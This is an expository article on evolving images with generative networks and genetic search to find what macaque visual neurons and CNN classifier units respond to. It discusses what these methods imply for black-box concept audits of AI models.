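# What experiments that evolve images for visual neurons teach about finding a model's concepts through queries alone

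## Finding what a neuron or a model responds to by testing inputs

Neurons in the visual areas of the brain fire more often when an animal sees some images than when it sees others. To find out what a particular neuron responds to, neuroscientists show the animal images and count the neuron's electrical pulses, called spikes, after each one. In a closed-loop experiment, a computer uses these counts to choose the next images. It keeps the images that drew the most spikes, varies them, shows the variants, and repeats this until the neuron fires strongly. People who audit artificial intelligence (AI) models from outside have much the same task. They can query a model by sending it an input and reading its response, but they cannot see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its gradients (how the output would shift with each small change to the input) or its internal activations. Such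 a model is called a black box. A concept audit tries to find out which concepts the model has learned, including ones its makers never intended.

In the simplest case, an experimenter testing a neuron or querying a model gets back one number per image, often a noisy one, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible images. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) estimate that a patch of only 100 by 100 pixels can form about 10^3,010 images in pure black and white, 10^24,082 in shades of gray and 10^72,247 in color. A typical session with a monkey allows 1,000 to 3,000 presentations in 20 to 40 minutes, according to Wang and Ponce (2022) in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, so what the experimenter learns depends largely on which images they choose to show.

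### Neurons and units

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Its receptive field is the restricted area of the retina where light can influence that firing, following the usage in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959). Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual area, V1, then pass through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex, on the side and underside of the temporal lobe. Along this path, receptive fields grow, responses tolerate larger changes in an object's position and size, and the stimuli that drive neurons become more complex, as the review *Shape recognition* summarizes.

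Wang and Ponce list the stimuli customarily used in the laboratory as oriented bars for V1, curved shapes for V4, and categories such as faces for inferotemporal cortex. Stimuli that reliably drive V1 have much less effect in inferotemporal cortex, according to *Cortical mechanisms of sensory learning and object recognition*, so the experimenter's guesses get worse there. In *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) pictured a neuron's responses as a landscape over images and found that the peaks get sharper from V1 to inferotemporal cortex and that a search takes longer to reach them.

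An artificial network consists of layers of elements much simpler than biological neurons. Each element typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes the total through a fixed function. In an image classifier, the last layer has one element per category, which outputs the score for that category, such as "tiger shark". A "unit" here is a neuron, a small group of neurons that an electrode records together, or one number computed inside a network or at its output.

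### The formula and the loop

The notation of Wang and Ponce fits a neuron and a network equally well:

r = f(G(z)) + ε

Here z is a latent vector, a list of numbers that acts as a code for an image, and G is a generator, a trained network that turns the list into a picture. The function f gives the unit's average response to that picture. A single measurement also contains chance variation, ε, and r is the number the experimenter writes down. The search is for the code with the highest average response:

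z* = argmax E[f(G(z))]

where E stands for the average over the noise and "argmax" for the z at which that average is largest. Searching for the input that makes a unit respond most strongly is activation maximization.

Almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static, so G is used to narrow the search space, the set of images the search can reach. The generator that Ponce and colleagues used had learned from more than a million photographs, and it turns 4,096 numbers into a color image of 256 by 256 pixels. It also has an image prior, a tendency to produce some kinds of picture more readily than others. The search can't find a picture that G cannot make, however strongly the unit would respond to it. The space is still huge for a budget of 3,000 presentations, which is too few to vary each of the 4,096 numbers separately even once.

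In the experiments of Ponce and colleagues, each round of the loop starts with 40 codes, which G turns into images. In the first round, these are random gray textures. A monkey keeps its gaze on a small point while each image appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a short blank. The computer counts the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image comes on, subtracts the background rate and ranks the codes. It keeps the ten best unchanged for the next round and makes 30 new ones by recombining codes that drew high firing rates and adding random changes. The loop runs for up to 250 rounds. Ordinary pictures mixed in among the synthetic ones show whether the neuron's responsiveness is drifting. This kind of search is a genetic algorithm, and an image that it reaches is called an evolved image. Other search methods can be used instead, such as CMA-ES, which samples around a moving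 center.

The procedure doesn't use any knowledge of how f works inside, so running it on a hosted classifier instead of a monkey changes only the step that reads the response.

"The best image" is less definite than the formula suggests. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, distinguish a true peak, where any change to the stimulus lowers the response, from a ridge, along which the stimulus can change without affecting the response (an invariance). They also describe saddles, where a stimulus is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another, and point out that no experiment can prove that a stimulus produces the highest possible response.

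They also report a result that bears on the choice of search space. It applies to layered circuits in which every neuron's output rises with its input, no layer has more neurons than the one before, and the connections between layers are non-degenerate (roughly, none duplicates another). When the stimulus consists of the raw inputs to such a circuit, the response cannot peak inside the allowed set, so the best stimulus always lies on its boundary. The experimenter's limits on contrast or total energy therefore help determine which stimulus is best.

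Treating f as fixed is an approximation. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face-selective neurons in macaques start with a code suited to detecting a face, then rapidly switch together to one suited to telling individual faces apart, so a single spike count can mix the two codes.

### From a glass slide to automated search

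A person ran the first version of the loop. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) described recording from the cat's visual cortex with Torsten Wiesel in 1958. For about a month, the cells would not respond to spots of light. They had tried for three or four hours to get a response from one cell when, as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot, and only when that dark line was within a narrow range of orientations.

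After this accident, Hubel and Wiesel began varying their stimuli deliberately. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. When small spots of light failed, they changed the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until the cell responded clearly. One cell fired strongly to a vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, but did not respond to the same slit turned horizontal or to a disc that covered the entire receptive field. The weakness of this method is that a person has to think of the right stimulus or find it by chance.

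In the 1970s, physiologists began using a method called Alopex to choose each new stimulus, first in the frog's visual tectum, a midbrain area. According to DiMattina and Zhang, Alopex makes random changes to the current stimulus, computes how those changes correlate with changes in firing, and adjusts the stimulus accordingly. *Stimulus optimisation in primary visual cortex* (2001) describes a pixel-by-pixel search in monkey V1. The search quickly produced stimuli that agreed with conventional measurements, even for complex cells, which respond to a suitably oriented line anywhere in their receptive field. Repeated runs on the same complex cell ended in patterns with different phases, meaning that the light and dark bands had shifted. This is expected when the search reaches a ridge, a range of stimuli that drive the cell about equally well. An experimenter who stopped after one run would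 have mistaken the arbitrary position of the bands for part of what the cell responds to.

Alopex adjusts a single stimulus to increase a neuron's response and can get stuck at a local maximum. A genetic algorithm is less likely to get stuck because it keeps a population of stimuli. Charles Connor's group at Johns Hopkins University used genetic algorithms to study the higher visual areas. Yamane, Carlson and colleagues, in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (2008), started from 50 random three-dimensional shapes and used each neuron's responses to select which shapes would have altered descendants, usually for eight to ten generations. When time allowed, they repeated the process from a new random start. For one neuron, models fitted to each run predicted the responses in the other with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Across 95 neurons, such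 models accounted for only 32% of the explainable variation in response. Carlson and colleagues also evolved two-dimensional shapes for neurons in V4 and reported in 2011 that these neurons respond selectively to sharp curvature.

Yamane and colleagues wanted many descendant shapes, including those that drew weaker responses, because these show where a neuron's tuning falls off. In their view, the shape that drew the strongest response cannot by itself reveal what information the neuron encodes. Later work that reports only the final image omits the evidence from weaker responses.

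Researchers studying artificial networks faced the same problem, but they could compute the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the image, which physiologists cannot do for a neuron. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They started from random pixels and repeatedly moved the image a step along the gradient while holding its overall magnitude fixed. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the unit's response could have varied much more irregularly with the image. Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that, more generally, an unconstrained search tends to end in high-frequency noise that the unit responds to strongly.

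Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, dealt with the noise by using the gradient to adjust a generator's input code, so that every candidate was an image the generator could produce. Ponce and colleagues kept the generator but replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm, which made the search usable on both a living neuron and a model behind a web service.

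### Three claims an audit can make

A concept is a property of inputs on which a model's response depends systematically, including for inputs that were not used to find it. Stripes or a grass background could be concepts. A concept need not have a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also counts coherent, reusable units of information that have no natural human description. The review's example of an easily interpreted neuron responds strongly to the word "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and manipulating it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. An outside auditor who can only query the model cannot manipulate the neuron. Nor can the auditor reach the various things that interpretability researchers call "features", which according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)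 are all internal parts of a model on which one can intervene. The auditor can intervene only on the input, so the definition refers to inputs.

When a search ends with a high-scoring image, the weakest claim an auditor can make is that this image produces a high response. Showing the image again is enough to check that claim. If the unit is noisy, this check is necessary, because the top score among thousands of measurements is partly due to luck.

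It is a bigger step to say that a particular property of the image causes the response. If Hubel and Wiesel had stopped at the first burst of firing, they could have wrongly reported a cell that responds to black dots. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, which leaves unclear whether the grass contributes. They argue that if an image synthesized from scratch also contains grass, we can be more confident that the grass matters. The argument has some force, but a generator trained on photographs may add grass because lawn mowers often appear on grass in its training data. *Feature Visualization* warns that with a learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the model and which from the prior.

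A controlled change, such as removing the grass from an image but leaving the mower and querying again, is better evidence. Yamane and colleagues made a similar change when they removed the depth cues from their shapes. One neuron still fired at 44 spikes per second, compared with 54 with the cues, so a flat outline was nearly sufficient for it, but most of the neurons they tested lost much of their selectivity. Looking at the image that evoked the strongest response is a poor substitute for such tests. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found that people judged what drives a unit substantially better with synthetic images than with no reference images, but little or no better than with natural images.

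An audit most needs to show that the model uses the property on ordinary inputs, but a synthetic image may lie far from anything the model receives in practice. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports a test in which people saw images that strongly activate a unit, then picked which of two new natural images would also strongly activate it. People scored well above chance after seeing synthetic images, and higher still after seeing natural ones. So evolved images carry information about ordinary inputs, though less than one might expect from how strongly they activate the unit.

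A unit inside a larger system can respond to a concept that the system doesn't use. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving policy that activates a "passenger pickup" concept even though the concept has no effect on what the car does. Similarly, the firing of a neuron in inferotemporal cortex may or may not affect the animal's behavior. This problem is smaller for an auditor than for a physiologist, because a model's output score is already part of its behavior. The auditor still has to show that the property changes the score on the images people actually submit.

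### Where the two settings differ from the start

The neuron corresponds to the classifier's output score, and each image presentation corresponds to a query. A fixed classifier normally returns the same score for the same image, without fatigue. Money or the provider's rules limit the number of queries, whereas the monkey's willingness to continue limits the number of presentations. Researchers don't know in advance what a neuron in inferotemporal cortex responds to, but a classifier's score has a label. A score labeled "lawn mower" presumably rises for lawn mowers, and the auditor wants to know what else raises it. A search that only maximizes the score may just produce a clear image of a lawn mower, which wouldn't answer that question.

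Many classifiers convert their raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, and *Feature Visualization* points out that the easiest way to raise one category's probability is often to make the other categories unlikely. An auditor who sees only probabilities may therefore evolve an image that gets a high probability despite containing little evidence for the category, because it contains even less for the others.

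The argument for using the generator may also be weaker for a model. Ponce and colleagues reasoned that a brain learns from real-world images, so the images that drive its neurons best should share the statistics of those images, which their generator had learned. This is reasonable for a monkey, but an auditor may not know what data a model was trained on, and an unintended concept could be a watermark or a camera artifact that a generator trained on ordinary photographs rarely produces.

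## Monkey neurons that guided the synthesis of their own images

Ponce and colleagues ran their search on inferotemporal cortex in six macaque monkeys. They also ran it on V1 in a seventh, where they could check the results against decades of earlier work. Most of the monkeys had a permanent array of electrodes in the cortex, so the researchers could return to the same site on another day. Some electrodes isolated a single neuron, and others recorded a small group of neurons, called a multi-unit site.

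### How a run worked

Each round, or generation, consisted of 40 synthetic and 40 reference images, and the monkey saw each once. A full run of 250 generations therefore took 20,000 presentations over one to three hours. The monkey earned a drop of water or juice for holding its gaze steady through two to seven images.

The gray textures of the first generation had some of the statistics of photographs but no recognizable objects. The group looked for codes that would make the generator reproduce these textures. The resulting images were blurred, but they were good enough for a random start. Any color in a final image arose during the neuron-guided search.

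To breed new codes, the computer turned firing rates into chances of becoming a parent:

p_i = exp(0.5 s_i) / Σ_j exp(0.5 s_j)

Here s_i is the number of standard deviations by which the response to image i exceeded the average of its generation. A code one standard deviation above average was about 1.65 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. This mild selection makes sense because each score is a single noisy spike count. Each of the 30 new codes took about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other, and every number then had a one-in-four chance of a random change. The monkey saw the images of the ten surviving codes again in the next generation, so a code that had scored well by luck was likely to lose its place.

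The reference images were faces, body parts, places and simple line drawings. They stayed the same throughout, so any adaptation of the neuron or drift in the recording should alter the responses to them too. If firing to the synthetic images rises while firing to the reference images stays flat or falls, the synthetic images have become more effective at driving the neuron. An auditor querying a hosted model could likewise use fixed reference inputs to notice if the provider changes the model partway through.

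### Neuron Ri-10

The neuron that the group documented most fully is Ri-10, a single neuron in the posterior part of monkey Ri's inferotemporal cortex. At the start of the run, the reference images drove it harder than the synthetic ones. Over 210 generations, its firing to the synthetic images rose by 51.5 spikes per second, while its firing to the reference images fell by 15.5. (The journal article prints both figures as changes "per generation", which must be a slip, since the neuron would have ended up firing more than 10,000 times a second. An earlier version of the article, by Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, in *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, gives the same figures without those words.)

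The run ended with a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, round, pink and brown region containing several small dark spots. The group repeated the experiment from scratch on two other days and got the same arrangement. The object was always towards the left of the image, as expected for a neuron in the right hemisphere, which receives signals from the left half of the visual field. The three images were not identical. The neuron may tolerate some variation, its responses are noisy, and a random search takes a different path each time. Repeat runs can't separate these causes, but they do show which details of a single image to discount, as with the complex cells in V1.

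Two days after the first run, the group showed the neuron 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each generation, repeating each picture 10 to 12 times. Among the natural images, monkey torsos and faces drew the strongest responses, and five of the top ten showed a monkey's head and torso. Inanimate and straight-edged objects drew the weakest. According to the preprint by Ponce and colleagues, the strongest response to a natural image was 104 spikes per second, and the strongest to a synthetic image was 130. Because these are averages over repeated presentations on a different day, spike counts that were high by chance during the search can't explain the difference.

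The natural images also helped to interpret the evolved image, a brown shape with a spotted pink top that is hard to name on its own. The ranking of the photographs connected this shape with monkeys.

### The other sites

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such experiments in inferotemporal cortex. Responses to the synthetic images increased significantly in 45 of them, with average gains of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Average responses to the reference images changed by −11 to 9 spikes per second, and the change was significant in 15 experiments.

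The group also compared the highest response to any evolved image with the highest response to any natural one. The evolved maximum was significantly higher in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. In the other 21, the search, which started from gray textures, did about as well as the best natural image but not detectably better. The advantage varied between animals. In the preprint, which covers 35 experiments, the evolved images had a significantly higher maximum in 9 of 15 experiments with monkey Ri and in none of the 4 with monkey Gu. The comparison also depends on the natural images used. Some sites were tested with 2,550 and others with only 108, and a larger set might have contained a stronger stimulus.

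The one exception was site Ge-7, in the central part of monkey Ge's inferotemporal cortex. Its best natural images showed a caretaker who visited the animals every day in a protective mask and gown. They drew an average of four more spikes per second than the best evolved image, a difference of 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. The images that evolved for this site bore some resemblance to the caretaker, although the search had no access to the photographs. Ponce and colleagues argue that even here the evolved image is useful because it contains the features that drive the site without the incidental content of a photograph. That is plausible, and editing the mask or the gown out of the photographs would test it directly. Of all the results in the experiments, Ge-7 is also the closest to what an auditor hopes to find, because its response reflects one system's history and involves a stimulus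 that nobody would have put on a standard list. But the group could recognize this response only because the picture set included the caretaker.

Other sites led to simpler images. Ge-15 repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, just left of where the monkey was looking. The dot may be an eye, since earlier work found neurons nearby that respond best to a single eye. Ge-17, which responded selectively to monkey faces, produced two large black dots side by side on a tan area with a lighter area below. A site in monkey Y1 that responded to scenes produced straight-edged shapes, and one in monkey Jo produced a small black square.

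To test whether repeat runs agree without relying on visual judgment, the group measured the similarity between pairs of final images and checked whether a simple cutoff could separate pairs from the same site from pairs from different animals. They tried 20 similarity measures. Using the best measure for each, they detected no difference between how well the cutoff worked for neurons and for units in two artificial networks. But they had only 19 same-site pairs for the main version of this analysis, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

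Repeated runs can agree because of an artifact of the image generator rather than a preference of the neuron. Some of the evolved images contained a patch with a stereotyped shape, always to the right of center. The group traced it to the generator because it appeared in the same position in many contexts, including simulated runs with no neuron. They considered it easy to recognize and discounted it. If they had only repeated runs on one neuron, though, the patch could have appeared each time and looked like a stable preference. Runs on different units, or with no unit at all, are needed to expose this kind of error.

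The experiments in V1 tested the method against a known answer. The group measured each site's preferred orientation with gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), then analyzed the orientations in the part of each evolved image that fell inside the receptive field. Across six experiments, the two orientation profiles had an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 after shuffling, and the match was significant in five. The search thus recovered a property that physiologists had already established by other means, even though nobody had designed the image space around stripes.

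The method also worked with a coarser signal. In three monkeys, the group used the average response of the whole array, up to 32 sites, as the score. The average rose, and firing increased significantly at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites in the three animals. When the sites on an array had similar preferences, the resulting images resembled those from single sites. However, the average can rise even when a large minority of sites show no significant increase, as happened in the first animal.

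### Predicting responses to new images

If an evolved image reveals what the neuron responds to more generally, then natural images that resemble it should evoke more spikes than ones that don't, even though the search never used them. Ponce and colleagues tested this prediction in their most important experiment for interpreting evolved images.

The researchers measured how similar two pictures were by correlating the activations they produced in the 4,096 elements of fc6, a later layer of the image classifier AlexNet. For another neuron in monkey Ri, Ri-17, the evolved image was a pink shape with a dark outline, two dark circles and a vertical line between them. Among about 100,000 photographs, the 100 closest matches had an average correlation of 0.38 with this image, compared with 0.06 for 100 from the middle of the ranking and −0.14 for the 100 farthest. These correlations measure similarity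 between pictures and do not involve the neuron's response. The nine closest matches were cats, dogs and monkeys. The farthest were places, straight-edged textures and objects with long, straight contours, which makes it less likely that the animals came up only because the collection contains so many of them.

For the test, the group ran three or four new searches on one unit in each of three monkeys. After each search, they took the best final image and found the ten nearest photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten farthest. They showed all of these to the same unit in the same session, together with the 40 images of the last generation. The evolved images drew the strongest responses, the nearest photographs came second, and the middle and farthest groups drew the weakest. With each step from near to middle to far, the response fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes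 per second, depending on the monkey.

The prediction could have failed, since nothing in the search forced the neuron to respond to those photographs. But it is coarse, because it only ranks three groups of pictures and doesn't estimate how strongly the neuron will respond to any one of them. Even the nearest photographs drew much weaker responses than the evolved images. In the preprint, they averaged 31 spikes per second against 59 for the evolved images in monkey Ri, 26 against 39 in Gu, and 21 against 38 in Y1. The nearest photographs therefore lack something in the evolved images that matters to these neurons. A sharper test would add photographs that resemble the image evolved for a different neuron. Many neurons in a face-preferring region would fire more to a terrier than to a building, so a stronger response to the nearest photographs than to distant ones doesn't establish that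 an evolved image captures what is specific to its neuron.

The closest matches also need careful interpretation. For monkey Y1, whose array responded mostly to places, their most frequent labels included "espresso maker", "rock beauty" (a fish) and "whiskey jug". The group noticed that these pictures all contained long contours, which the labels don't describe. In the preprint, the label "monkey" applied to 9% of the closest matches for Ri, 4% for Y1 and 1.3% of the photographs overall. The difference between the two animals was just short of statistical significance. Y1's rate was also three times the base rate, which is a little awkward for an array that responded mostly to places. One explanation is that the generator, or the similarity measure, biases the results towards animals regardless of which neuron guides the evolution.

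Ponce and colleagues also concluded, on weaker evidence, that a neuron tolerates less change in a stimulus that is closer to the neuron's optimum. Neurons in inferotemporal cortex usually keep their ranking of images when the images are moved, resized or rotated. The group tested this with three natural and three evolved images, and the ranking held up better for the natural ones. But they had picked the natural images from the near, middle and far groups, which evoke clearly different responses, whereas the evolved images all came from the final generation. Noise alone will easily reorder images that drive a neuron about equally well.

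### How complex the evolved images are

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, used the same generator on a larger scale, with CMA-ES in place of the genetic algorithm. They ran 264 experiments in two monkeys, at sites on the border of V1 and V2, in V4 and in inferotemporal cortex. The reference images set a demanding standard because they were chosen for driving the site being tested. The final synthetic images beat these references in 97% and 89% of experiments at the V1/V2 border in the two animals. In inferotemporal cortex they did so in only 61% and 55%, so the method is less dependable in the region where researchers most need it.

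They mainly asked how much detail the evolved images contain. They broke each image down into simple wave patterns and measured what fraction of the available patterns they needed to reconstruct it. They averaged this fraction over nine levels of accuracy to get a "complexity ratio", which is low when an image is easy to compress.

| Images | Median complexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Gabor patches (small, blurred patches of stripes) | 0.001 |
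| Solid shapes with curved outlines | 0.033 |
| Starting textures | 0.033 |
| Evolved images, monkeys A and B | 0.161 and 0.162 |
| Random drift, no neuron | 0.196 and 0.204 |
| Shuffled codes | 0.224 and 0.226 |
| Photographs | 0.489 |

The two controls near the bottom of the table help separate the neurons' effect on the images from the effect of the search itself. For the shuffled codes, Rose and colleagues put the numbers in each run's final code in a random order, which changes the picture. For random drift, they ran the search without a neuron and scored each code by its closeness to an arbitrary target, as far from the center of the code space as the evolved code had been. Complexity rose from 0.033 to about 0.2 in these runs. A search that travels this far through the generator's space will produce complex images even without a neuron, so the rise from 0.033 to 0.16 in the real experiments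 is not evidence that neurons respond best to fairly complex images. The evidence that the neurons had an effect is that the evolved images ended up about a fifth less complex than the drifting ones. They also had fewer distinct parts, about 51 compared with 60 or more for the controls.

Rose and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode something like a segmented part of an object, simpler than a whole scene but richer than the bars and curves of traditional experiments. The comparison with the controls supports the claim that it is simpler than a whole scene, but the exact level of complexity is less certain. In most experiments the images were two to three degrees of visual angle wide, larger than the receptive fields of many sites in the earlier areas, and the parts of an image outside a neuron's receptive field can change freely as the image evolves. Many of the sites were multi-unit,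 so one image may combine the preferences of several neurons. Complexity also did not differ systematically between areas, which would be surprising if the ratio measured only what the neurons encode. The researchers treat their values as an upper limit.

The shuffled codes also show what the generator tends to produce by default. When Rose and colleagues had a separate network label the images, it assigned plant labels (trees, grass, flowers) more often to the shuffled images and animal labels more often to the evolved ones. Because both sets came from the same generator, this comparison is better evidence that the neurons respond to animal features than the labels of the evolved images alone. The evolved images were also slightly more similar than the shuffled ones to the parts of photographs that the monkeys chose to look at, with scores of about 0.47 for the evolved images and 0.44 for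 the shuffled ones. The difference was reliable in both monkeys.

### Does the method avoid assumptions?

Ponce and colleagues present the method as a way to study neurons without assumptions about features or semantic categories. In the preprint they went further and called the generator's image space "unbiased". They dropped that word from the corresponding passages of the journal article, which describes the space as constrained only by the statistics of natural images.

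Even this claim is too strong, because human categories shaped the generator's search space, although no one typed a category into the search. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) describes the method of Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, who built the generator. They trained networks to match a target image both pixel by pixel and in the features that a deep network extracts, since the exact position of every fine detail matters little to how similar two images look. One application was to reconstruct photographs from the activations in AlexNet, and the generator in the monkey experiments learned to do this from layer fc6. Its training photographs came from ImageNet, which people had sorted into categories, and AlexNet had learned to predict those categories.

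Ponce and colleagues checked how wide a range of images the generator can produce. They picked pictures unlike its training photographs, including a Monet painting, an image of Neptune and a diagram of curved shapes, and found codes that reproduced them approximately. They then replaced the neuron with a formula that scored each image by its closeness to one of these targets, and the genetic algorithm found similar pictures. These tests show that the space of images is broad and that a search can move around in it, which Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, later examined more systematically with artificial networks. Some pictures may still be harder to reach than others. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, acknowledge that the image prior matters and note that most of this generator's images lack whole objects.

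A generator's style can also make an image look stranger than what the neuron responds to. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) controlled for this in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* by having the generator redraw ordinary photographs. People still recognized the redrawn faces and most often described them as "face", "man" or "woman". Images evolved for face-selective neurons drove those neurons about as strongly as real faces did, but people most often called these images "monkey", and only 4% of the descriptions were "face". Since the generator can draw a recognizable face, its style alone can't explain why the evolved images don't look like one.

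The claim is fair in a narrower sense, because the experimenter doesn't have to guess the feature in advance. One procedure produced stripes in V1, a black square and something like a masked caretaker. The assumptions now lie in the generator's training, where they are harder to see. The test on new photographs is not fully independent of them, because ImageNet shaped the generator, the similarity measure and one of the two photograph collections. A rising score wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it can occur even if the search is only finding the closest match to the neuron's preference that the generator makes easily.

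## The same search run on artificial networks

A physiologist can't find out whether an untested picture would have driven a neuron harder, because the recording session ends after a few thousand presentations. Artificial networks have no such limit, so Xiao and Kreiman ran the search from the monkey experiments, which they call XDream, on units in image classifiers. They had the networks' weights, but the search did not use them.

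The networks are outdated designs from 2012 to 2017, and researchers who can compute gradients now have more elaborate tools. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes recent methods that adjust the prompt of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, until its pictures excite the chosen unit. The old experiments still matter because Xiao and Kreiman could check the search against known answers. Output units have labels, and for hidden units, which have none, they could at least measure the response to all 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet and find the one that excited the unit most.

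The researchers also built a few units by hand. One kind responded to a pattern inside a central disc and was suppressed by the same pattern in a surrounding ring. The search produced images confined to the disc, whatever its size. Another unit preferred a horizontal pattern in the center with a vertical one around it, and the search found that combination too.

### The goldfish unit

Xiao and Kreiman evolved images for the output unit that scores "goldfish" in CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They started from 20 random codes and ran 500 generations of 20 images, or 10,000 queries in all. The score rose quickly and leveled off around generation 300.

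The best of 10,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet scored 30.67, and the best in the whole collection scored 40.55. Both show goldfish. The evolved image scored 72.42, 1.79 times as much as the best photograph. Xiao and Kreiman call this ratio the relative activation and call any image with a ratio above 1 a "super stimulus".

The random sample is a weak baseline here. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 10,000 random photographs include only about ten goldfish, and anyone who knew the unit's label would query it with goldfish from the start. The full collection is a much harder test because it has more than a thousand goldfish pictures and includes the photographs CaffeNet was trained on.

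The evolved image outscored every photograph, which shows that a search guided only by scores can reach responses that no available photograph produces. The wide margin also shows that the score doesn't measure how closely an image resembles a real goldfish. If it did, an evolved image could hardly have scored so much higher than the photographs. The score is a raw total with no fixed ceiling, taken before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. An image may raise it by containing more of whatever the unit adds up, or a purer version of it, than any real fish does.

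The evolved image's score of 72 doesn't make it a better picture of the concept than a photograph that scores 40. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), the preprint of the same work, describes the image that evolved for CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" unit as having features reminiscent of loudspeakers but not showing a realistic object. Nguyen and colleagues, who searched the same kind of generator with gradients, found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognizable it is.

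The score also doesn't show which property of the image matters, which could be the color, the outline, the eye or some combination. Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, investigated this for the "goldfish" output of a different classifier, ResNet50. They used gradients and another generator, and most of their images were patches of orange, often with a small dark spot like an eye. This suggested that the classifier relies on color. To test this, they altered the colors of 50 real photographs per category and counted how many the classifier still labeled correctly.

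| Change to the photographs | Goldfish | Snail | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 45 | 48 |
| Converted to gray | 34 | 44 | 48 |
| Red and green swapped | 40 | 40 | 49 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 48 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 49 |

With color removed, the classifier missed 14 more goldfish, one more snail and no more zebras, so color matters for the goldfish label. But it still recognized 34 of the 50 gray goldfish, so shape or texture is often enough. In the last row, swapping green and blue turns orange into a deep pink, and the classifier missed only two more goldfish than before the swap. Kıral and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on the red channel. "Orange", the obvious name for what the generated images have in common, is therefore too narrow. An auditor could run this color test on a hosted classifier, since it needs only photographs and queries.

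### Different layers and architectures

Xiao and Kreiman repeated the experiment on about 100 units in each of four layers (early, middle, late and output) of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the evolved images activated the units significantly more than the best photograph in ImageNet. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 (p = 0.2) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (p = 0.09), where the evolved images did not activate the units significantly more than even the best of 10,000 random photographs. These tests compare the units of a layer as a group, so the search could fail on individual units in the other 26 layers.

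The exceptions may occur because a unit in an early layer responds to a simple pattern in a small patch of the image. Thousands of photographs contain so many different small patches that some may already activate the unit almost as strongly as any image could. Consistent with this, the preprint reports that for units in CaffeNet's second layer, a search that adjusted raw pixels did about as well as one that used a generator, but it did poorly for later layers. When a unit prefers a simple pattern, the generator and even the search itself may add little.

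The preprint also reports that relative activation rose higher in the late layers of every network, and in the middle layers of most, than in the early and output layers. Someone who can see only a classifier's final scores should therefore expect evolved images to beat photographs by a smaller margin than in the most striking hidden-layer results.

Searching with photographs alone is slow. As Xiao and Kreiman sampled more photographs at random, the best response grew roughly with the logarithm of the number sampled, so each tenfold increase in queries brought a similar gain. For late layers, photographs from only ten categories gave clearly worse results than the same number from all 1,000. An auditor's test set drawn from a few familiar categories has the same weakness.

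### Generators and targets with different training

The generator's training had relied on AlexNet and ImageNet, so it might have had an unfair advantage on CaffeNet, or on any network trained with the same photographs. The results on five other architectures count against an advantage specific to CaffeNet. To test whether shared training photographs mattered, Xiao and Kreiman used PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's architecture but was trained to classify scenes instead of objects. The search found super stimuli in all four layers. They then trained a second generator on photographs of places, and it worked about equally well on the object network and the scene network.

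Generators that rebuild photographs from CaffeNet's fourth layer or higher gave broadly similar results, though the one based on the output layer did somewhat worse. The same generators tended to work well regardless of which layer was targeted, so an auditor may not need a generator that matches the model.

However, a high score under a mismatched generator doesn't guarantee an informative picture. Nguyen and colleagues found that their images looked best when the target was CaffeNet and tended to get worse as the target's architecture became less like CaffeNet's. They could not tell whether this was because of the mismatch or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks.

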